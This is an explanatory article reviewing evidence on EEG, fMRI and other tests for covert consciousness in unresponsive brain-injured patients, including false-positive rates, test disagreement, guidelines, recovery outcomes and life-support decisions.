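Repeated testing greatly increased false positives. One method, which asks patients to count vibrations, gave a false positive in 14% of patients after one run and in 63% after seven. This is a concern for studies that test patients many times. *Advancing EEG-based assessment of consciousness and cognition in prolonged disorders of consciousness* (du Bois, Korik and colleagues, 2026), for example, reports above-chance detection of imagined movement in 74% of 42 patients over repeated sessions. Eleven of those patients had locked-in syndrome. The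 study's rule for admitting patients to further training was one of the three with high false-positive rates, at 22%. That rule was only part of the study's evidence, but until someone measures the false-positive rate of the whole procedure, the 74% is weak support for the view that one in four is too low.

The 2024 study cites four of the ten analyses, including the power comparison and Claassen's classifier, for its EEG methods. But its average error rate among unresponsive patients who had EEG alone was probably well below 23%, because only 13% of them passed. Gorenshtein's team also worked from published descriptions, and two attempts to rebuild the same method sometimes gave very different results. The team's recordings can't be used to estimate how often patients who hear commands but don't follow them would pass, and they include no fMRI.

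The same work contains evidence of missed responses. Another EEG method detected imagined hand movements in only 9 of 47 awake stroke patients (19%) asked to imagine them, although nobody could verify that the patients did.

### Why fMRI and EEG hardly agree

If fMRI and EEG both detect people who can follow commands, they should tend to pick out the same patients. A statistic called kappa measures how much two tests agree beyond what chance would produce:

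kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Bodien and colleagues measured agreement between the tests using kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.02 to 0.04 between fMRI and EEG, and 0.09 to 0.15 between the bedside examination and either brain test.

Poor sensitivity lowers kappa, but on its own it would not usually lower it this far. Suppose that half of all patients can follow commands, and that each test detects 40% of them, misses people independently of the other test and never gives a false positive. Each test would pass 20% of patients. Both would pass 8% and both would fail 68%, so they would agree on 76%. Chance alone would produce 68% agreement (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8). Kappa would be (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.25.

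Bodien and colleagues suggest that patients' awareness may fluctuate between tests, or that fMRI and EEG may measure different abilities. Fluctuation alone isn't enough to explain the result, because the example already allows a patient to pass one test and independently miss the other. Different abilities could explain it, since someone might be able to imagine playing tennis in a scanner but not to keep trying to move a hand during an EEG, or the reverse. In that case, "responded on fMRI or EEG" combines two groups of patients who may have little in common.

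False positives would also lower agreement, since two tests rarely make the same random mistake. Agreement would be lower too if nearly everyone had the ability, because the tests would then differ mainly in which people they missed by chance.

The published counts fit either of these last two explanations. Of the 122 participants who had both tests, 61 passed at least one, so if the tests were about equally easy to pass, about 29% passed each one. If there were no false positives, a kappa of 0.03 would mean that 93% of the patients could follow commands and each test detected 31% of them. But the same numbers result if only half could follow commands and each test detected 37% of those and gave false positives in 21% of the rest.

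Both sets of numbers are illustrations, and kappa is imprecise in a group this small. A true kappa of 0.2 is also compatible with the data. If there were no false positives, that would mean about 67% could follow commands, close to the 65% from the standard correction. Repeating the same test in the same patients would help distinguish the explanations. If false positives are common, patients who pass once should often fail the next time. If nearly everyone has the ability, patients who fail at first should pass later sessions at a rate well above that of recordings made without commands.

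## Should hospitals test unresponsive patients routinely?

None of the American, European or British guidelines requires hospitals to test every unresponsive patient, and the evidence doesn't yet justify it. The evidence does support testing when a center that can do the test is available and the result could change a decision, especially whether to withdraw life support. A positive result is then a good reason to wait, but a negative result should carry very little weight, because most of the patients who recovered well in the main outcome studies had tested negative.

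### What the guidelines say

A 2018 guideline from the American Academy of Neurology and two partner organizations covers patients whose disorder of consciousness has lasted at least 28 days. Doctors may use functional imaging or EEG if repeated bedside examinations leave doubt about awareness, or if something prevents a valid examination. If the test suggests awareness that the examination missed, they may examine the patient more often and delay any cut in rehabilitation. Both recommendations use "may," which marks the guideline's weakest level of recommendation.

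The European Academy of Neurology went further in 2020, recommending that doctors consider task-based fMRI for patients who don't follow commands at the bedside, though this too is a weak recommendation. It also advised doctors to classify each patient by the best result from the examination, EEG or imaging. That rule protects patients whose abilities the examination missed, but it also allows one false positive to decide the diagnosis. That year, the UK's Royal College of Physicians left the tests out of routine assessment and called for more research first.

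In April 2026, Kazazian, Kolisnyk and colleagues wrote in *Towards the use of functional near-infrared spectroscopy as an assessment tool* that professional societies endorse testing only in select cases where bedside assessments are inconclusive. Hawkins overstated the societies' position a month later by writing that many now recommend routine testing. Few specialists use the tests, and only 28% of the experts in the 2024 Delphi survey used active tasks.

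### Does a positive result predict recovery?

The best evidence comes from Jan Claassen's group at Columbia. In its 2019 study, the group enrolled consecutive patients in a neurological intensive care unit who did not respond to commands, tested them repeatedly with EEG, and followed them for a year. Forgacs (2019) summarized the outcomes in *Cognitive-Motor Dissociation in Patients Admitted to ICUs After Acute Brain Injuries*. In 2022, Jennifer Egbebike, Claassen and colleagues published a larger study of 193 patients. Inside Precision Medicine reported the results in *Covert Brain Activity Predicts Recovery After Acute Brain Injury*.

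| Study and outcome | Cognitive motor dissociation | No cognitive motor dissociation |
|---|---|---|
| 2019: followed commands by hospital discharge | 8 of 16 (50%) | 26% |
| 2019: good outcome at 12 months | 7 of 16 (44%) | 12 of 84 (14%) |
| 2022: good outcome within 12 months | 11 of 27 (41%) | 17 of 166 (10%) |

A "good outcome" meant that the person could be left alone for up to eight hours a day, though many people at that level still need daily help. The 2019 patients with cognitive motor dissociation were about three times as likely to reach that level as those without it. Hawkins describes them as over four times more likely, but that figure is a ratio of odds.

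The 2022 study only partly replicates the 2019 one, because the first of its two groups, with 100 patients, appears to consist of the 2019 patients whose outcomes were known. The second group had 93 patients. Subtracting the 2019 counts leaves good outcomes in 4 of 11 new patients with cognitive motor dissociation and 5 of 82 without it. Chance would produce a difference that large only about 1% of the time, so the new patients support the earlier finding, though only 11 of them had cognitive motor dissociation.

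Cognitive motor dissociation also predicted recovery after the researchers accounted for age, cause of injury and coma score on admission. At any given time, patients with it were reaching a good outcome at 5.6 times the rate of patients without it (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 12.5).

This doesn't show that the tests predict recovery better than an experienced doctor using everything else in the patient's record. The commentary *Can EEG and fMRI Help Predict Who Will Recover Consciousness* points out that the Danish CONNECT-ME study, which used fMRI and EEG in intensive care, didn't compare its predictions with ordinary clinical ones. Some other studies have found no link between covert consciousness and recovery, according to *The Covert Consciousness Dilemma* (McDonough, 2026).

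Negative results predicted much less than positive ones. In the 2022 study, 10% of patients who tested negative had a good outcome, compared with 15% of all patients. Because so many patients tested negative, they still accounted for 17 of the 28 good outcomes. A hospital that gave up on everyone with a negative result would have given up on most of the patients who later did well.

Neither study shows that testing improves outcomes. Patients whose brains can still follow a command probably have less damage and might have recovered just as well without being tested. To find out whether testing helps, researchers would need to compare patients whose doctors receive the results with similar patients whose doctors don't.

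### Decisions on life support

Testing could affect survival by changing what doctors and families decide. About 70% of deaths in neurological intensive care follow a decision to withdraw life-sustaining treatment, according to *Consciousness in Neurocritical Care Cohort Study Using fMRI and EEG (CONNECT-ME)*, the Danish study's protocol. If doctors wrongly conclude that a patient will never regain consciousness and withdraw treatment, the patient dies and the prediction appears correct. Including such deaths in outcome data can then make the same prediction look more reliable for the next patient.

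The timing of these decisions makes testing difficult. McDonough reports that after traumatic brain injury, withdrawal often happens in the first three days. In Claassen's 2019 study, the median time to a positive result was four days after admission to intensive care. Repeated tests also gave inconsistent results. In the four patients with the most sessions, only 6 of 26 recordings were positive, so a single recording would usually have missed them. Testing is therefore unlikely to prevent many premature withdrawals unless doctors and families also wait longer and repeat the test.

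After a positive test, the family still has to ask what the patient would have wanted, given a better but far from certain chance of recovery. Six of the 16 patients with cognitive motor dissociation in the 2019 study died, four after withdrawal of life support and two after progressing to brain death. All six had developed further medical complications. Hawkins estimates that about 60% of patients with the condition don't recover partial independence and that 15 to 30% never regain consciousness. Some families who wait because of a positive test will see a relative survive in a state the relative would have refused.

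Forgacs concluded that anyone using these results in decisions about life support needs to understand precisely how the tests can be wrong. He also wanted other researchers to replicate the findings before doctors relied on them. He still thought that patients who test positive should continue to receive aggressive care, which is reasonable if the alternative is an irreversible decision based on uncertain evidence.

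### Pain, care and what to tell the family

Michael Young, a neurologist at Massachusetts General Hospital, has been interviewing people who recovered from covert consciousness. One man described conversations he had heard while people around him thought he was unaware. Young told McDonough that the man's memories remain traumatic, and that staff might have treated him differently if they had detected his awareness.

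Hospitals can treat unresponsive patients as though they may be aware without scanning them. Hawkins, who works in palliative care for people with brain injuries, argues that staff should presume consciousness whatever the test shows, because treating a conscious person as unconscious is the worse mistake. Staff would speak to every patient, explain what they were doing, and consider pain relief even when they saw no sign of pain. Pain medicine can make a patient drowsy and interfere with rehabilitation, so doctors would have to keep reviewing the dose.

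If staff follow this advice, testing adds little to everyday care. It matters more for deciding who gets scarce care, such as a place in rehabilitation. McDonough reports that unresponsive patients often fail to meet the admission criteria for rehabilitation facilities and end up in long-term care with few helpful treatments. A positive result could be evidence for admitting them. But if rehabilitation centers started requiring one, they would exclude conscious patients who failed the test.

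Hawkins also considers distress unrelated to physical pain. A conscious patient who can't move or speak may feel fear or anxiety and has no way to seek distraction. Nobody knows how common this is among patients with cognitive motor dissociation. The possibility is a good reason to offer them music, familiar voices and a comfortable room, but it is too uncertain to justify telling a family that their relative is suffering.

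Hawkins reports that doctors have no professional guidance on how to explain the results to families. Some relatives may be distressed to learn that the patient might be conscious and suffering, while others may find their visits more meaningful. In one recent study, people making decisions for patients said that including these results in a prognosis was helpful, particularly when the finding was associated with long-term recovery. That supports offering the results to families, but it doesn't show that they led to better decisions.

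David Fischer, a neurologist at the University of Pennsylvania, told McDonough that it isn't very helpful to tell a family only that a relative is conscious, because their next question is how to communicate. When families ask whether the patient knows they are there, he tells them he doesn't know. A doctor explaining a positive result could say that the patient's brain responded to instructions during the test, and that this improves the outlook in intensive care without guaranteeing recovery. After a negative result, the doctor should say that the test found no response but that the patient may still be aware.

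### Why hospitals aren't ready to test everyone

A few hospitals already offer the tests. Massachusetts General Hospital's Emerging Consciousness Program provides fMRI and EEG as a clinical service, along with remote second opinions. Its leaders would eventually like community hospitals to record the data and send it to Boston for interpretation. That could ease the shortage of experts, but each hospital would still need staff to give the instructions properly and collect usable recordings.

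Most hospitals also lack an agreed procedure. In *Cognitive Motor Dissociation*, Claassen, Kondziella and colleagues called for common protocols and said that a widely used test should be reliable, reproducible, cheap, noninvasive and linked to outcomes that matter to patients. fMRI is expensive, and staff must move a critically ill person to the scanner. Head movement can also distort the signal far more than brain activity changes it, which can leave the family without an interpretable result.

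Bodien and colleagues likewise want researchers to standardize, validate and simplify the tests before hospitals adopt them widely. NewYork-Presbyterian, whose researchers took part in the 2024 study, also calls for validation and standardization, so that the condition "does not continue to go unrecognized". Waiting can harm patients whose treatment ends before hospitals adopt the tests.

Karnig Kazazian, Martin Monti and Adrian Owen put more weight on that cost. In a 2025 review of how to bring brain imaging into clinical care, they argued that hospitals can overcome the barriers of cost, technology and expertise, and they considered which patients would benefit most. Their case for selective testing is compatible with much of what the 2024 study's researchers want. The two groups differ mainly on how much hospitals should do before the validation is complete.

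Testing everyone could also take time away from careful bedside examinations. Hawkins warns against letting scans replace these examinations, since a more rigorous one sometimes finds awareness without a scan. A hospital that can't repeat a standard examination several times would probably help more patients by making that possible before it starts routine testing.

### Cameras, light and stories

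Simpler equipment could make testing easier to repeat. In the 2025 study of SeeMe, the camera system that detects small facial movements, researchers told 37 comatose patients to open their eyes, smile or stick out their tongues. SeeMe detected eye-opening in 30 of the 36 patients with usable eye recordings, and clinicians detected it in 25. SeeMe was ahead of clinicians in 16 of its 30 cases, level with them in 11 and behind in 3.

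A voice can make someone open their eyes even if they don't understand the words, so the researchers also checked whether the movements matched the instruction. *Computer vision detects covert voluntary facial movements in unresponsive brain injury patients* reports that eye-opening was 81% specific to the command "open your eyes". But the researchers could analyze only 423 of the 872 videos, and breathing tubes often hid the mouth. SeeMe, the computer vision tool, could still usefully add to the bedside examination.

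Near-infrared spectroscopy, the light-based test, works at the bedside and is safe for people with metal implants. Kazazian and colleagues estimate that setup takes 20 to 40 minutes. In one intensive care study they describe, 8 of 32 patients responded when told to imagine playing tennis.

*Near-Infrared Spectroscopy to Assess Covert Volitional Brain Activity in Intensive Care*, a Copenhagen study, shows that the method is far from ready for routine use. The researchers excluded 14 of 50 patients because of poor recordings. When they judged the display by eye at the bedside, they missed five of the eight unresponsive patients in whom computer analysis later detected covert brain activity. Patients who showed this activity had higher odds of following commands within a week (odds ratio 3.1), but the confidence interval ran from 0.7 to 15.8, so the link could be due to chance.

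Kazazian and colleagues also cite a study that put the specificity of near-infrared spectroscopy at 84%, because 37 of 44 patients who didn't respond to commands at the bedside tested negative. That calculation counts the other seven as false positives, but the review separately describes seven patients from the same study as covertly aware. If they are the same seven, which seems likely given the matching numbers, a hospital can't use the 84% to judge how often the test is wrong.

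Listening tests don't require sustained effort from patients. Alkhoury, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging meaning-induced neural dynamics to detect covert cognition via EEG*, played audiobooks to two adolescents whose examinations indicated a vegetative state. One listened to less than six minutes of Dr. Seuss. The researchers used the language model GPT-2 to estimate how surprising each word was in context, then checked whether the EEG changed with the amount of surprise. In both patients, the real surprise values predicted the EEG better than nearly all of 1,000 shuffled versions (permutation test, p = 0.0175 and 0.0035), which suggests that their brains were processing meaning as well as sound.

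Both adolescents had already passed command-following tests, so the study doesn't show that the method finds people those tests miss. *Disorders of Consciousness, Language and Communication Following Severe Brain Injury* reports that an earlier EEG listening test failed to detect language processing in two healthy people and in two patients who had shown language abilities at the bedside. Claassen and colleagues say that a response to passive listening isn't enough to infer awareness, because the patient hasn't deliberately done anything.

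### Controlling a tone

Columbia researchers have also begun giving patients feedback while they try to follow commands. In October, Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *A Brain-Computer Interface May Give Unresponsive ICU Patients a Voice* (2026) described a study of this approach. Patients heard beeps through headphones, and a recorded voice asked them to change the frequency by trying to open and close their hands. A computer analyzed their EEG as they tried, changed the tone, and played encouragement when they succeeded.

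The researchers tested 41 unresponsive patients within days of their injuries. Healthcare in Europe's *BCI could help comatose patients communicate* (2026) reports that about one in three could control the tone after brief training, including every patient in whom a separate test had detected cognitive motor dissociation. This success rate is about twice the 15% rate in Claassen's 2019 study. Immediate feedback may help patients understand the task and stay attentive, but some of the extra successes could also be chance, which researchers could measure with a ghost response check.

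In *Development of a brain-computer interface for patients in the critical care setting*, Eliseyev, Gonzales and colleagues (2021) tried an earlier version of the system with 18 intensive care patients and 5 healthy volunteers. They wanted patients to be able to use the system at any time, without waiting for a cue, which would matter to someone who suddenly needed pain relief.

A patient who changes a tone on request isn't yet communicating, because they haven't answered a question. Claassen calls the system "only a first step". Researchers have obtained yes/no answers from a few patients with other methods. In one near-infrared study that Kazazian and colleagues review, one of five minimally conscious patients answered all five questions consistently.

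Even reliable yes/no answers would rarely be enough for patients to make their own decisions about life support. Informed consent requires a person to understand the risks and alternatives, and these patients tire easily and lose attention. Hawkins expects only a small subset to be capable of informed consent. She thinks being able to express simple needs could still improve the other patients' lives and give them back some control, even if they never recover physically.
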